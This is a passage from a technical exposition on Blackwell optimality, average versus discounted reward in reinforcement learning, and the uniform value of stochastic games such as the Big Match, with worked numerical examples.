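A policy that is optimal at one rung is also optimal at every lower rung, and the Blackwell-optimal policies are those that are optimal at every rung. With n states, any policy that is optimal at d = n − 2 is Blackwell optimal. The last pair in the table shows that a lower rung is not always enough, because it needs three states (a start, a waiting state and an end) and d = 1 is the first rung that separates its two streams. Gaubert and colleagues show that in deterministic MDPs with whole-number rewards of size at most W, a d of order √(n log W) is enough, which can be far below n − 2.

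Dewanto and Gallagher expand the value in powers of the interest rate (1−γ)/γ, with a common factor of 1/γ in front. Each coefficient after the bias satisfies the equation for a bias, with the negative of the previous coefficient in place of the reward, so we can compute the later terms by solving the same kind of problem repeatedly. In the last pair of streams, the bias of a state is the reward still to come. A reward of 1 is outstanding for one step in the first stream and for two in the second, so their next coefficients are −1 and −2, a penalty of 1 for each step of waiting.

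An agent can also reach a given rung by discounting with a γ close enough to one, and lower rungs may need less patience. For deterministic problems, Gaubert and colleagues show that 1/(1−γ) = 24W · C(2n, d+4) is enough when d + 4 is at most n, where C again counts combinations. With ten states and W = 1, this gives 27,360 for gain, 116,280 for bias and 372,096 for the next rung. Allamigeon and colleagues have since improved these bounds considerably. For problems with random transitions, they also give the first such bounds that hold however the states connect.

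Economists who study growth without discounting use a related criterion called overtaking, which appears in von Weizsäcker's *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon* (1965). One stream is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high at every date from some point on. When θ = 0, option A stays 10 ahead of option B forever. When θ = 0.01, B makes up the 10 in a thousand payments and then stays ahead. Some streams cannot be ranked this way. The running totals of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … differ by +1, −1, +1, −1, …, so neither stream overtakes the other. An overtaking-optimal policy therefore need not exist, as Jonsson explains in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2017). Veinott's remedy was to average the lead over time, and Blackwell's was to discount it and let γ go to one. For stationary policies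 with equal gain, both amount to comparing biases. Here the biases tie at −1/2, and the next term in the expansion around γ = 1 is larger for the first stream, whose discounted value is higher by (1−γ)/(1+γ). Jonsson derives both remedies from axioms about preferences. *On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon* proves that overtaking-optimal paths exist in continuous problems with enough convexity.

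### When the agent has to estimate θ

An agent that must estimate θ from noisy payments has trouble near the jump at θ = 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 40,000 observations to estimate θ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and about 4 million to get within 0.001. If θ is exactly 0, the agent can't prove it with any number of observations.

*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) begins with an example in which one policy has a long-run average reward, or gain, of 2 per step and another has a gain of 2 + θ. The first policy also has better immediate rewards. The learner knows everything except θ, which lies in a small interval around 0. The first policy has the higher gain if θ is negative, and the second does if θ is positive. If θ = 0, the gains tie and the first policy is better on bias. There is a single best policy for every value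 of θ, but when θ = 0 the learner can never rule out a tiny positive θ, which would make the second policy optimal.

A learner might simply pick the best policy for its current estimate. If θ is 0, however, noise makes the estimate positive about half the time, so the learner keeps returning to the wrong policy however much data it has. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE (Higher Order Policy iteration Epsilonized), avoids this by treating near-ties as ties. At each step t it

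1. estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the data so far;
2. computes which policies are optimal at the desired rung, ignoring shortfalls smaller than t^(−1/4) at the lower rungs;
3. recommends one of these policies, then takes a random action to gather more data.

The tolerance shrinks more slowly than the estimation errors, which fall roughly like t^(−1/2). Eventually the errors are small enough relative to the tolerance that they no longer break real ties, and the tolerance itself is too small to hide a real difference. The probability of recommending a wrong policy therefore goes to zero as time goes to infinity, at every rung, including Blackwell optimality. This can take a long time, since the tolerance reaches 0.01 only after 100 million steps.

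Knowing when to stop is harder. Suppose the learner must at some point announce a policy and be right with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true MDP. Boone and Tuynman prove that it can do so in finite time if and only if the true MDP has exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if, in every state, no other action leads to a higher gain, and no action that ties on gain has a higher sum of immediate reward and expected bias of the next state. Both gain and bias are computed for the policy itself. Every bias-optimal policy is Bellman-optimal, but other policies can be too. In the example at θ = 0, only one policy is bias-optimal, but more than one is Bellman-optimal.

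The condition is the same whichever optimality criterion the learner is aiming for, even though average-optimality is a weaker requirement. If two policies are Bellman-optimal, arbitrarily small changes to the MDP can make either of them the only average-optimal one. The proof does this by subtracting a tiny amount from the reward of every action that the favoured policy does not take, then giving every action a tiny chance of a random jump and adjusting the rewards to compensate. No finite amount of data can distinguish the original MDP from all of these altered versions, so any policy the learner announces would be wrong in some of them.

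When the Bellman-optimal policy is unique, it stays optimal under all sufficiently small changes. It is then also the only bias-optimal and the only Blackwell-optimal policy. HOPE can stop once every MDP that is still plausible has the same unique Bellman-optimal policy.

These results assume a communicating environment, so the learner can explore without falling into a trap. The one-off choice between A and B violates this assumption, because an agent that picks one never gets to try the other. Boone and Tuynman suggest that accepting a policy whose gain is within some ε of the best could avoid their negative result. At θ = 0.001, an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 on the gain does not need to find out which option is better.

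### The dispute over discounting in reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise discounted value, even for tasks that have no natural discount. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue against this in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. Their main argument concerns problems with too many states to store a separate action for each. The program then uses a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. The policy that is best from every state may not be among them, and then each policy the formula can represent may be better than another from some states and worse from others.

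Suppose that at each step the agent is in state X with probability 0.7 and in state Y with probability 0.3, whatever it does. Action a gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and action b does the reverse. The agent cannot tell the states apart, so it must always use the same action. At γ = 0.5, always taking a is better starting from X and always taking b is better starting from Y, so discounted value alone does not determine which policy is best. Always taking a has a gain of 0.7 and always taking b has a gain of 0.3, so a is better by average reward.

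Raising γ also resolves this example. When γ is above 5/7 (about 0.714), always taking a is better from both states, because its higher gain outweighs the one reward lost at the start. Naik and colleagues reply that how high γ must be depends on the environment, which the learner does not know, and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches one.

One could also rank policies by a weighted average of their values across states. If the weights are the fractions of time that the policy spends in each state, the agent's expected reward is g at every step. The normalised value is then g for every γ, so the discount factor does not affect the ranking. But common algorithms, instead of maximising this average, choose the action with the highest estimated discounted value in each state, and that choice does depend on γ. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a reward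 of 1 now and a reward of 2 after a delay. If the delay is five steps, the larger reward is worth more only when 2γ⁵ exceeds 1, so γ must be above about 0.87.

The remaining possibility is to weight states by where the agent starts, which does define an optimisation problem, despite the paper's title. Naik and colleagues reject this weighting because it gives too much importance to the start of an unending life. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. Someone choosing between A and B cares about the first payment, which average reward leaves out.

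Dewanto and Gallagher add practical arguments for average reward. It has no γ to tune, and a policy that always ends up in the same set of recurring states has the same gain from every starting state. Researchers usually judge a trained agent by its undiscounted score, which is closer to the gain than to a discounted value. In Dewanto and Gallagher's experiments with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, low values of γ led to worse policies and high values to slower learning. On a 25-by-25 grid, the best policy required a γ of at least about 0.83.

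*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which discounting keeps an agent from reaching its goal. The agent can move left or right along positions 0 to 5, and the goal is at 5. Walking there from 0 costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps, and nothing afterwards. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. For γ below about 0.916, staying has the lower discounted cost, even though its undiscounted cost is infinite and the walk's is 15. Average reward correctly ranks reaching the goal, with a gain of 0, above staying, with a gain of −1. But every policy that eventually reaches the goal has a gain of 0, so bias is needed to pick the lowest-cost route.

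Average reward can be less selective than Blackwell optimality even in a recurrent MDP, where every policy keeps returning to every state, contrary to what Dewanto and Gallagher state. Suppose that in state 1 the agent can collect a reward of 2 and move to state 2, or collect 1.5 and move to state 2 with probability 1/2, otherwise staying put. State 2 pays 0 and leads back to state 1. Both policies visit both states forever, and both have a gain of 1. From state 1, however, their values are 1/(1−γ) + 1/(1+γ) and 1/(1−γ) + 1/(2+γ), so the first is better at every positive γ. Their biases from state 1 are 1/2 and 1/3, so bias can matter even when the agent revisits every state.

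The claim supports their proposal for tasks that end, such as a game. If the agent stays in a final state with reward 0, every policy has a long-run average reward of 0. They suggest sending the agent back to the start instead, so that policies can differ in average reward. In two test environments, an average-reward learner on the modified task reached the same score as a total-reward learner, and reached it sooner. But the two objectives can conflict. Suppose one policy earns 10 in an episode of 10 steps and another earns 12 in 20. The second has the higher total per episode, but it averages only 0.6 per step, compared with 1 for the first. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) reports such an effect. Agents trained on the continuing versions of simulated robot tasks and video games accepted more frequent resets in exchange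 for higher rewards.

The main argument for discounting is that it makes the mathematics simpler, in particular by guaranteeing that repeated guesses at the values converge. Without discounting, adding 5 to the guess for every state also adds 5 to the next guess, so the error never shrinks. This error doesn't affect the choice of actions, which depends only on differences between the values of states, and some average-reward methods remove it by fixing the value of one reference state, but it complicates the theory. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) studies temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value of a state after each observed step. In the average-reward version, separate runs on the same problem may converge to different values. Earlier convergence theorems also needed restrictive assumptions or gave bounds that worsened with the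 size of the problem. To close this gap with the discounted version, the paper proposes an algorithm that draws samples from two independent runs of the environment at each update.

Discounting also works without assumptions about how the states connect, and it reduces the noise in estimates of how changing the policy would affect its value. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a result that a γ below the Blackwell threshold can improve performance when rewards are rare, because the values are easier to estimate. A discounted agent also takes early rewards into account automatically, while an average-reward agent needs at least one further optimality criterion to do so.

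Theory for average-reward learning has advanced quickly, but the October 2026 monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* still lists many of its basic statistical questions as open. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) argues that researchers should develop this theory directly instead of adapting discounted results. Some discounted proofs rely on the starting distribution to guarantee that the agent visits every state often enough. These proofs fail under average reward because the starting distribution's influence fades over time.

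### Subtracting the average reward

The expansion also suggests a way to make discounted learning easier at high γ. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) subtract an estimate of the average reward from every reward. This removes the term g/(1−γ), which is the same for every state in the problems they consider and so doesn't affect the choice of actions. They illustrate this with a loop of three states, where the agent earns 3 on leaving the first and 0 on leaving the other two.

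| γ | Values of the three states | Values after centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

The centered values barely change with γ, and they approach the biases 1, −1 and 0 as γ approaches 1. Without centering, a learner at γ = 0.99 has to estimate numbers near 100 accurately enough to detect differences of 1 or 2. Adding a constant c to every reward makes this harder by raising every value by c/(1−γ), a shift that centering also removes.

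The estimate of the average reward must be accurate, because an error of k shifts every centered value by k/(1−γ). A running average of past rewards works if the agent is evaluating the policy it follows. If the agent is learning about a different policy, that average converges to the wrong number, so Naik and colleagues update the estimate using the prediction errors of the value estimates. In their tests on a queueing problem, Q-learning with centering lost no performance as γ approached one.

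Wan and colleagues tested the method on 21 larger tasks with five widely used algorithms. Centering improved all five. Their long-term performance still declined at high γ, but much less sharply than without centering. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports a similar decline in some tasks. Centering lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best under the discounted objective. An agent whose γ is too low for the task will still learn the wrong policy.

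Schneckenreither's algorithm goes further by using two discount factors to approximate the higher rungs. In his example, the agent can repeat either the loop that pays 2, 0 or the loop that pays 0, 2. A γ of 0.999 is enough to find that the first loop has the higher bias. But once the agent has settled on that loop, going round the other one once does not lower the bias, because the same reward arrives just one step later. The learned values of the two actions are 0.493 and 0.492, too close to separate reliably. The algorithm breaks such near-ties with a second set of values at γ = 0.8, where the same two actions score 0.555 and 0.145.

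## Problems in which it always pays to wait a little longer

An agent can wait or switch. It gets no reward while it waits. If it switches at step k, it gets a reward of (k−1)/k at that step and at every later one, and it can't switch again. Switching at step 1 gives 0 forever, switching at step 2 gives 1/2 per step, and switching at step 100 gives 0.99 per step. This adapts Hutter's example of an agent that waits until the end of its life, but in his example the reward came only once.

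The normalised value of switching at step k is

γ^(k−1) · (k−1)/k.

Waiting one more step multiplies this by γk²/(k²−1), which is greater than 1 as long as k is below 1/√(1−γ). The agent should therefore switch at about step 1/√(1−γ).

| γ | Best step to switch | Reward per step afterwards | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.822 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.980 |
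| 0.999999 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The square root comes from balancing two losses. Waiting k steps loses about k(1−γ) of normalised value, and receiving (k−1)/k instead of 1 loses about 1/k. The total loss is smallest when the two are equal, where it is about 2√(1−γ). It goes to zero as γ goes to 1, so the best normalised value approaches 1.

At any given step, an agent prefers to wait if γ is high enough. At step 50, for example, this is true for every γ above 1 − 1/50² = 0.9996. As γ goes to one, the best policies therefore converge to "always wait", which is much worse than they are because it earns 0.

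No policy is Blackwell-optimal here. An agent that switches at step k would do better to switch at step k+1 whenever γ is above 1 − 1/k², and an agent that never switches would do better to switch at step 2. No policy is average-optimal either, because switching at step k has a gain of (k−1)/k, and switching later always gives a higher gain. Choosing the step at random doesn't help, because it only averages these gains, which are all below 1.

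The existence proof for finite MDPs relied on a largest discount factor at which two policies cross. Here the policies "switch at k" and "switch at k+1" cross at 1 − 1/k², so the crossings are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and there is no largest one below one. The proof doesn't apply because it assumes finitely many states, and this problem needs a separate state for each number of steps the agent has waited. If the agent had to switch by step 100, the problem would be finite and switching at step 100 would be Blackwell-optimal, with a Blackwell threshold of about 0.9999. With a deadline of step 1,000, the threshold would be about 0.999999.

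Nearly optimal policies do exist. Switching at step 200 has a gain of 0.995, and its normalised value is above 0.99 for every γ above about 0.999975. To choose this policy, an agent needs to know only that its discount factor is above that threshold.

The uniform value is the highest payoff level v such that, for every ε > 0, a single policy has a normalised value of at least v − ε for all γ close enough to one and averages at least v − ε over every long enough horizon. The uniform value of the waiting problem is 1, although no policy attains it.

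### When the limiting policy is safe

Economists face a similar question in growth theory, where a planner divides each year's income between consumption and saving. A more patient planner saves more at every level of income, so the optimal saving policies rise towards a limit as γ goes to one. The question is whether that limit is a sensible policy or, like "always wait", keeps postponing the benefits.

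In 1991, the economist Prajit Dutta showed that the limit of the discount-optimal policies is average-optimal if the problem is "value bounded", as *Stochastic Optimal Policies When the Discount Rate Vanishes* (Nishimura and Stachurski, 2006) explains. This condition compares the best raw discounted value V(x) from each state x with the value V(x′) from some fixed reference state x′. The difference V(x) − V(x′) must stay below a single constant for all states and all γ and, for each state, above some number that doesn't depend on γ.

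The waiting problem violates the upper bound. At γ = 0.99, the best raw value from the first step is 82, while the value for an agent that has already secured almost 1 per step is almost 100. At γ = 0.9999, the two values are about 9,800 and 10,000. The difference grows like 2/√(1−γ) as γ approaches 1, and choosing another reference state doesn't keep it bounded.

Value boundedness isn't necessary, however. In Kosoy's two-state trap, the raw values of the two states differ by 1/(1−γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1, yet staying out of the trap is optimal at every γ and also average-optimal.

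To check the condition, Nishimura and Stachurski imagine two copies of an economy that follow the same optimal policy but start with different incomes and have independent random shocks. They measure the time until the copy that started in the better state is no better off than the other. The initial difference in raw value is at most the expected time multiplied by twice the highest reward per step. If the expected time has a bound that depends only on the worse starting state, and not on γ, the problem is value bounded.

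In a standard growth model with random output, the limiting saving policy for an increasingly patient agent is average-optimal, provided that utility and production are bounded and some technical conditions hold. When income settles into a stable distribution, this policy maximises expected utility in the steady state, a version of what economists call the golden rule. The result holds because even a very poor economy tends to recover, and a lucky shock can then take it past a richer one. In the waiting problem, by contrast, an agent that has settled for 0.9 per step never catches up with one that has secured 0.99.

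Value boundedness always fails if utility has no upper bound, because the advantage of starting rich then has no upper bound either. Nishimura and Stachurski left open whether production also has to be bounded.

### From one stream of rewards to a choice among many

For a single stream of bounded rewards, the two ways of becoming patient always agree. Let A_T be the average of the first T rewards. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

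(1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) = (1−γ)²(A₁ + 2γA₂ + 3γ²A₃ + …).

The normalised value is therefore a weighted average of the running averages A₁, A₂, A₃, … As γ goes to one, the weight shifts towards later running averages. So if A_T converges to a limit as T goes to infinity, the normalised value converges to that limit as γ goes to one. Mathematicians call a result in this direction Abelian.

The converse is a Tauberian theorem, and it is harder to prove because the weighting could smooth out oscillations in A_T. But G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood showed that, for bounded rewards, if the normalised value converges as γ goes to one, then as T goes to infinity, A_T converges to the same limit.

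Discounting can still smooth out most of the oscillation. For example, rewards can come in blocks of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. Their running average then keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The normalised value also keeps oscillating as γ approaches one, but only between about 0.497 and 0.503.

The theorem applies to a fixed policy, since a policy produces a fixed stream of expected rewards. It doesn't cover an agent that can choose a different stream for each γ. Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin showed in 1992 that, for such an agent, the best average value and the best discounted value can have different limits. *General limit value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2013) uses a decision tree that makes the difference easy to calculate. The agent chooses a whole number n once, then receives 0 for n steps, 1 for the next n steps and 0 forever after.

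- Over a known horizon of 2n steps, the agent can choose n and average 1/2. This is the most it can get, because it has to earn as many 0s as 1s first.
- With discounting, the normalised value of choosing n is γⁿ(1−γⁿ). This is largest when γⁿ = 1/2, so the best n is the half-weight horizon, or about 69 at γ = 0.99. The best value approaches 1/4 as γ goes to one.
- The gain is 0 for every choice of n, because the 1s eventually stop.

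A patient agent's value is therefore 1/2, 1/4 or 0, depending on how one takes the limit. In this example, no single policy is nearly optimal for all γ near one. Choosing n = 69 gives 0.25 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.007 at γ = 0.9999. *Asymptotic properties of optimal trajectories in dynamic programming* (2010) describes the same pattern in Lehrer and Sorin's own example, where an optimal play is n zeros followed by n ones.

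Lehrer and Sorin also showed that if the best average over T steps converges uniformly as T goes to infinity, meaning at a common rate from all starting states, then as γ goes to one the best normalised value converges uniformly to the same limit. The reverse also holds. In the tree, convergence isn't uniform. However large T is, some state lies just before a run of T ones, so the best T-step average from there is 1 even though the long-run average is 0. In the waiting problem, the best normalised value's shortfall from 1 is largest at the first step, where it is about 2√(1−γ), so convergence is uniform and both limits are 1.

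Uniform convergence still doesn't guarantee a uniform value. Renault cites counterexamples by Monderer and Sorin and by Lehrer and Monderer, in which every sufficiently patient agent can do well with a policy chosen for its own horizon, but no single policy does well for all of them.

### The Big Match

Two-player games can cause similar problems even with finitely many states and actions. The best-known example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. At each step, an opponent secretly picks left or right and a guesser guesses which. The guesser receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and the opponent tries to keep the guesser's payoff low. Once the guesser guesses left, play stops and the guesser receives the payoff from that guess at every later step.

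| | Opponent picks left | Opponent picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Guess left | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| Guess right | 0, then play again | 1, then play again |

If the opponent tosses a fair coin at every step, every guess is right with probability 1/2, so the guesser can't expect more than 1/2 at any γ.

The guesser can also secure 1/2 if γ is known. Suppose that the guesser guesses left with probability p, and that playing on is worth 1/2. The normalised value is then

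- p + (1−p)γ/2 if the opponent picks left,
- (1−p)(1−γ/2) if the opponent picks right.

Both equal 1/2 when p = (1−γ)/(2−γ). The discounted game therefore has a value of 1/2 at every γ, and the guesser achieves it by using this p at every step. The probability of ending the game at each step is 0.0099 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.0001 at γ = 0.9999.

As γ goes to one, p goes to zero and the strategy becomes "always guess right". An opponent who always picks left then holds the guesser's payoff to 0. Keeping p at a small positive number doesn't help, because against an opponent who always picks right, the guesser will eventually guess left and get 0 forever.

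Letting p vary with the date fails too. The opponent can work out a date after which the guesser has almost no chance of ending the game, then pick "right" until that date and "left" from then on. If the guesser ends the game before that date, the payoff is 0 forever. If not, the guesser almost certainly keeps guessing "right" while the opponent picks "left", so the long-run average is again close to 0.

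In the discounted game, the players have finitely many pure actions but can randomise between them in infinitely many ways. The guesser's best p is different at every γ, so no stationary strategy can stay optimal as γ goes to one, unlike in the perfect-information games discussed earlier, where players don't need to randomise.

### Counting the opponent's moves

In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed that the guesser can secure almost 1/2 by using the history of play. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a version of their strategy. The guesser keeps a counter c, which starts at a whole number M. It goes up by 1 whenever the opponent picks right and down by 1 whenever the opponent picks left. At each step, the guesser guesses left with probability

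1/(c+1)².

If the opponent has often picked right, the guesser has already earned a lot and has little reason to risk ending the game. If the opponent has often picked left, the guesser has earned little, but ending the game looks more promising. When c reaches 0, the guesser ends the game for certain.

The formula makes the guesser's prospects independent of what the opponent does next. To see this, count every step before the end of the game as worth 1/2, and every step from then on as worth the final payoff of 0 or 1. With the counter at c, the guesser can expect at least

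c/(2(c+1))

at any future date. This is 0.45 for c = 9 and 0.495 for c = 99. If the opponent picks left, the guesser ends the game and gets 1 with probability 1/(c+1)², and otherwise continues with a counter of c − 1. If the opponent picks right, the guesser gets 0 with the same probability and otherwise continues with c + 1. The average works out to c/(2(c+1)) in both cases, so the bound holds at every date by induction.

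The actual payoffs before the end may be lower than 1/2 per step, but not by much in total. The counter can't fall below 0, so the opponent can have picked left at most M times more often than right. The guesser's expected average over the first T steps is therefore at least

M/(2(M+1)) − M/(2T).

With M = 99, the guesser averages at least 0.49 over every horizon of 9,900 steps or more, whatever the opponent does. Since the normalised value is a weighted average of these running averages, it is at least M/(2(M+1)) − M(1−γ)/2. The table compares what three strategies guarantee. The fixed probability is optimal at γ = 0.99, and the figures for the counting strategies are lower bounds.

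| γ | Fixed probability | Counting, M = 9 | Counting, M = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.450 | 0.490 |
| 0.99999 | 0.001 | 0.450 | 0.495 |

The uniform value of the Big Match is therefore 1/2. This means that for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that secures 1/2 to within ε for all γ close enough to one and all long enough horizons. The opponent can secure exactly 1/2 by tossing a coin at each stage, while the guesser can only come arbitrarily close.

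The guesser's counter must also be able to grow without limit. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) shows that if the guesser knows the date but has only a finite memory, however large, that the opponent can see, the opponent can hold the guesser's long-run average as close to 0 as desired. Memory can matter even if the opponent has to use the same probabilities at every step. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) gives the opponent a third action and proves that no strategy based only on the date and current state is then nearly optimal for all γ near one.

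### Games with finitely many states

Elon Kohlberg extended the result in 1974 to all finite games with only one state that play can leave, according to the history in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026). The general theorem followed in 1981, and Mertens and Neyman summarise it in a two-page note, *Stochastic games have a value* (1982). Under this theorem, every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value, provided both players see the state and each other's past actions.

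Their strategy generalises the counter. The player follows the stationary strategy that is optimal for a fictitious discount factor γ, but changes γ from step to step. A reward that is high relative to the value of the next state moves γ closer to one, which makes the player more patient. A low reward moves γ further from one, so the player concentrates more on immediate rewards.

The Big Match strategy fits this description. When the counter c is at least 1, guessing left with probability 1/(c+1)² is optimal for a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/(c(c+2)). A guesser with c = 99 therefore plays as if γ were about 0.9999. If the opponent's choices bring c down to 9, the guesser plays as if γ were about 0.99.

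The proof works only if the value of the discounted game doesn't fluctuate too much as γ approaches 1. Truman Bewley and Kohlberg had shown in 1976 that it doesn't. Near γ = 1, the value is a power series in some fractional power of 1−γ, so it converges and its total movement up and down is finite. For example, one game in Renault's tutorial has the value 1/(1+√(1−γ)), which is 0.909 at γ = 0.99 and approaches 1 as γ does. Such square roots can't occur in a finite MDP, where the values of policies are ratios of polynomials in γ.

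The theorem covers discounting and averages that start at the first step, but not every way of giving all dates nearly equal weight. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) considers averages over long windows that may start at any date. In the Big Match, no strategy of the guesser is nearly optimal for all such windows. Against the counting strategy, for instance, the opponent can pick right until the counter is very high, then pick left throughout a window that is long but much shorter than the time already played. The guesser is unlikely to end the game during that window and earns almost nothing in it. An average from the first step would also include the earlier period, when the guesser was usually earning 1 per step.

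*The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a more abstract kind of average. A translation-invariant charge assigns a weight to every set of dates. The set of all dates has weight 1, and shifting a set by one step leaves its weight unchanged. For every strategy of the guesser, some sequence of choices by the opponent and some such charge bring the guesser's expected payoff as close to 0 as desired. The opponent can still hold the guesser to 1/2 under every charge by tossing coins.

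### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent that can't observe the state has to act on its beliefs about it. Even with two states, it can have infinitely many beliefs, so Blackwell's theorem no longer applies.

In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille give an example with two states, bad and good, and two actions, which we can call "try" and "collect". The agent starts in the bad state. Trying moves it to the good state with probability 1/2, and once there it stays forever. Collecting gives a reward of 1 in the good state and nothing in the bad one, while trying never gives a reward. The agent sees neither the state nor its rewards.

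Each try halves the chance that the agent is still in the bad state but uses a step on which it could have collected. If the agent tries N times and then collects forever, its normalised value is γᴺ(1 − 2⁻ᴺ). The best N is 6 at γ = 0.99 and 13 at γ = 0.9999. As in the waiting problem, the best value approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, but the best policies converge to "always try", which earns nothing.

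Unlike the waiting agent, this agent can go back to trying after it has started to collect. Suppose it tries at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and collects at all other steps. The chance that it is still in the bad state goes to zero, and so does the fraction of steps it spends trying. Its gain is therefore 1, so the policy is average-optimal. For every ε, the policy is also within ε of the best discounted value for all γ close enough to one.

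No policy is Blackwell-optimal in this problem. If a policy ever collects and then tries on the next step, swapping the two actions gives a higher value for γ near one, because the agent is then more likely to be in the good state when it collects. A policy that never does this must either try forever, which earns nothing, or eventually collect forever, which leaves a fixed chance of being stuck in the bad state.

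Rosenberg and colleagues proved in 2002 that nearly optimal policies exist in every MDP with finitely many states, actions and signals, even if the agent can't see the state. For every ε, a single policy comes within ε of the best value for all γ close enough to one and all long enough horizons. The proof uses the fact that similar beliefs lead to similar rewards. If rewards are between 0 and 1, changing the agent's initial belief changes any policy's average reward, over any horizon, by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. The decision tree with n zeros and n ones doesn't have this property.

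Their policy may need to randomise. Xavier Venel and Bruno Ziliotto later proved that randomisation is unnecessary, according to Renault's tutorial.

### A game whose value never settles

A finite game has a uniform value if it has one player, even when the state is hidden, or if it has two opponents who can see the state. Jean-François Mertens conjectured in 1986 that the best discounted value would still converge in games where two opponents have incomplete information. *Zero-sum repeated games* (Ziliotto, 2013) disproved this with a game that has seven states and two actions per player. The players see each other's actions and the same signals, but not the exact state.

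Play moves back and forth between two regions. In one, player 1 receives 0 per step and decides when to leave. In the other, player 1 receives 1 per step, and player 2, who wants to keep the payments low, decides when to leave. Each player therefore wants to leave quickly, but leaving carries a risk of getting stuck forever with that player's worst payoff. To reduce the risk to 2⁻ⁿ, the player has to wait for n favourable signals in a row, each with probability 1/2, which takes about 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps on average.

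The trade-off is much like the one in the waiting problem. A player who accepts a risk of r loses about r from the risk itself and about 2(1−γ)/r from waiting, so the ideal risk is about √(2(1−γ)). But player 1 can only choose risks of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and player 2 can only choose 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

If the ideal risk is a power of 1/4, both players can choose it, and the value of the game is close to 1/2. If it is halfway between two such powers on a logarithmic scale, as 1/32 is between 1/16 and 1/64, player 1 can still choose it, but player 2 must take either twice or half that risk. This raises player 2's loss from 2 times the ideal risk to 2.5 times, so player 1's share is close to 2.5/(2 + 2.5) = 5/9.

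| 1−γ | Ideal risk | Can player 2 choose it? | Value approached along such γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁹ | 1/16 | yes | 1/2 |
| 2⁻¹¹ | 1/32 | no | 5/9 |
| 2⁻¹³ | 1/64 | yes | 1/2 |
| 2⁻¹⁵ | 1/128 | no | 5/9 |

The pattern continues as γ goes to one, so the value does not converge and the game has no uniform value. Ziliotto also constructs a variant in which the best average over T steps does not converge as T goes to infinity.

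Even without hidden states, the value can fail to converge as the discount factor approaches one if a player has infinitely many actions. Renault's tutorial describes a game with four visible states in which player 1 chooses the probability of leaving a bad state from the list 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, and player 2 can choose any probability up to 1/2. Leaving faster means a greater risk of getting stuck. The value tends to 1/2 along one sequence of discount factors approaching one. Along another, it stays at or below 4/9 in the limit because the list doesn't include the probability player 1 would like to use.

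## An agent whose planning horizon grows with its age

An agent receives a reward of 0.1 per step. It gets a one-off offer to give this up for a project that yields nothing for N steps and then 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the project has a normalised value of 0.99^N, which is above 0.1 only if N is at most 229. The agent therefore turns down a project with a 300-step delay, whether the offer comes on its first step or its millionth. Raising γ to 0.999 only extends the limit to about 2,300 steps.

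Letting γ go to one removes the limit on the planning horizon, but an agent must use a particular γ, and the problem often doesn't determine which. Hutter proposes fixed discount weights that make the horizon grow as the agent ages. This section therefore takes time to infinity with the discount sequence fixed, rather than taking γ to one.

### A weight for every date

The designer chooses a discount sequence w₁, w₂, w₃, … in advance, with one weight for each date. The weights never increase, and their sum is finite. Write W_k for the weight that remains at step k, which is w_k + w_{k+1} + …. The value of the rewards from step k onward is then

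V_k = (w_k r_k + w_{k+1} r_{k+1} + …) / W_k.

Dividing by W_k keeps the value on the scale of a single reward. Geometric discounting is the case w_k = γ^k.

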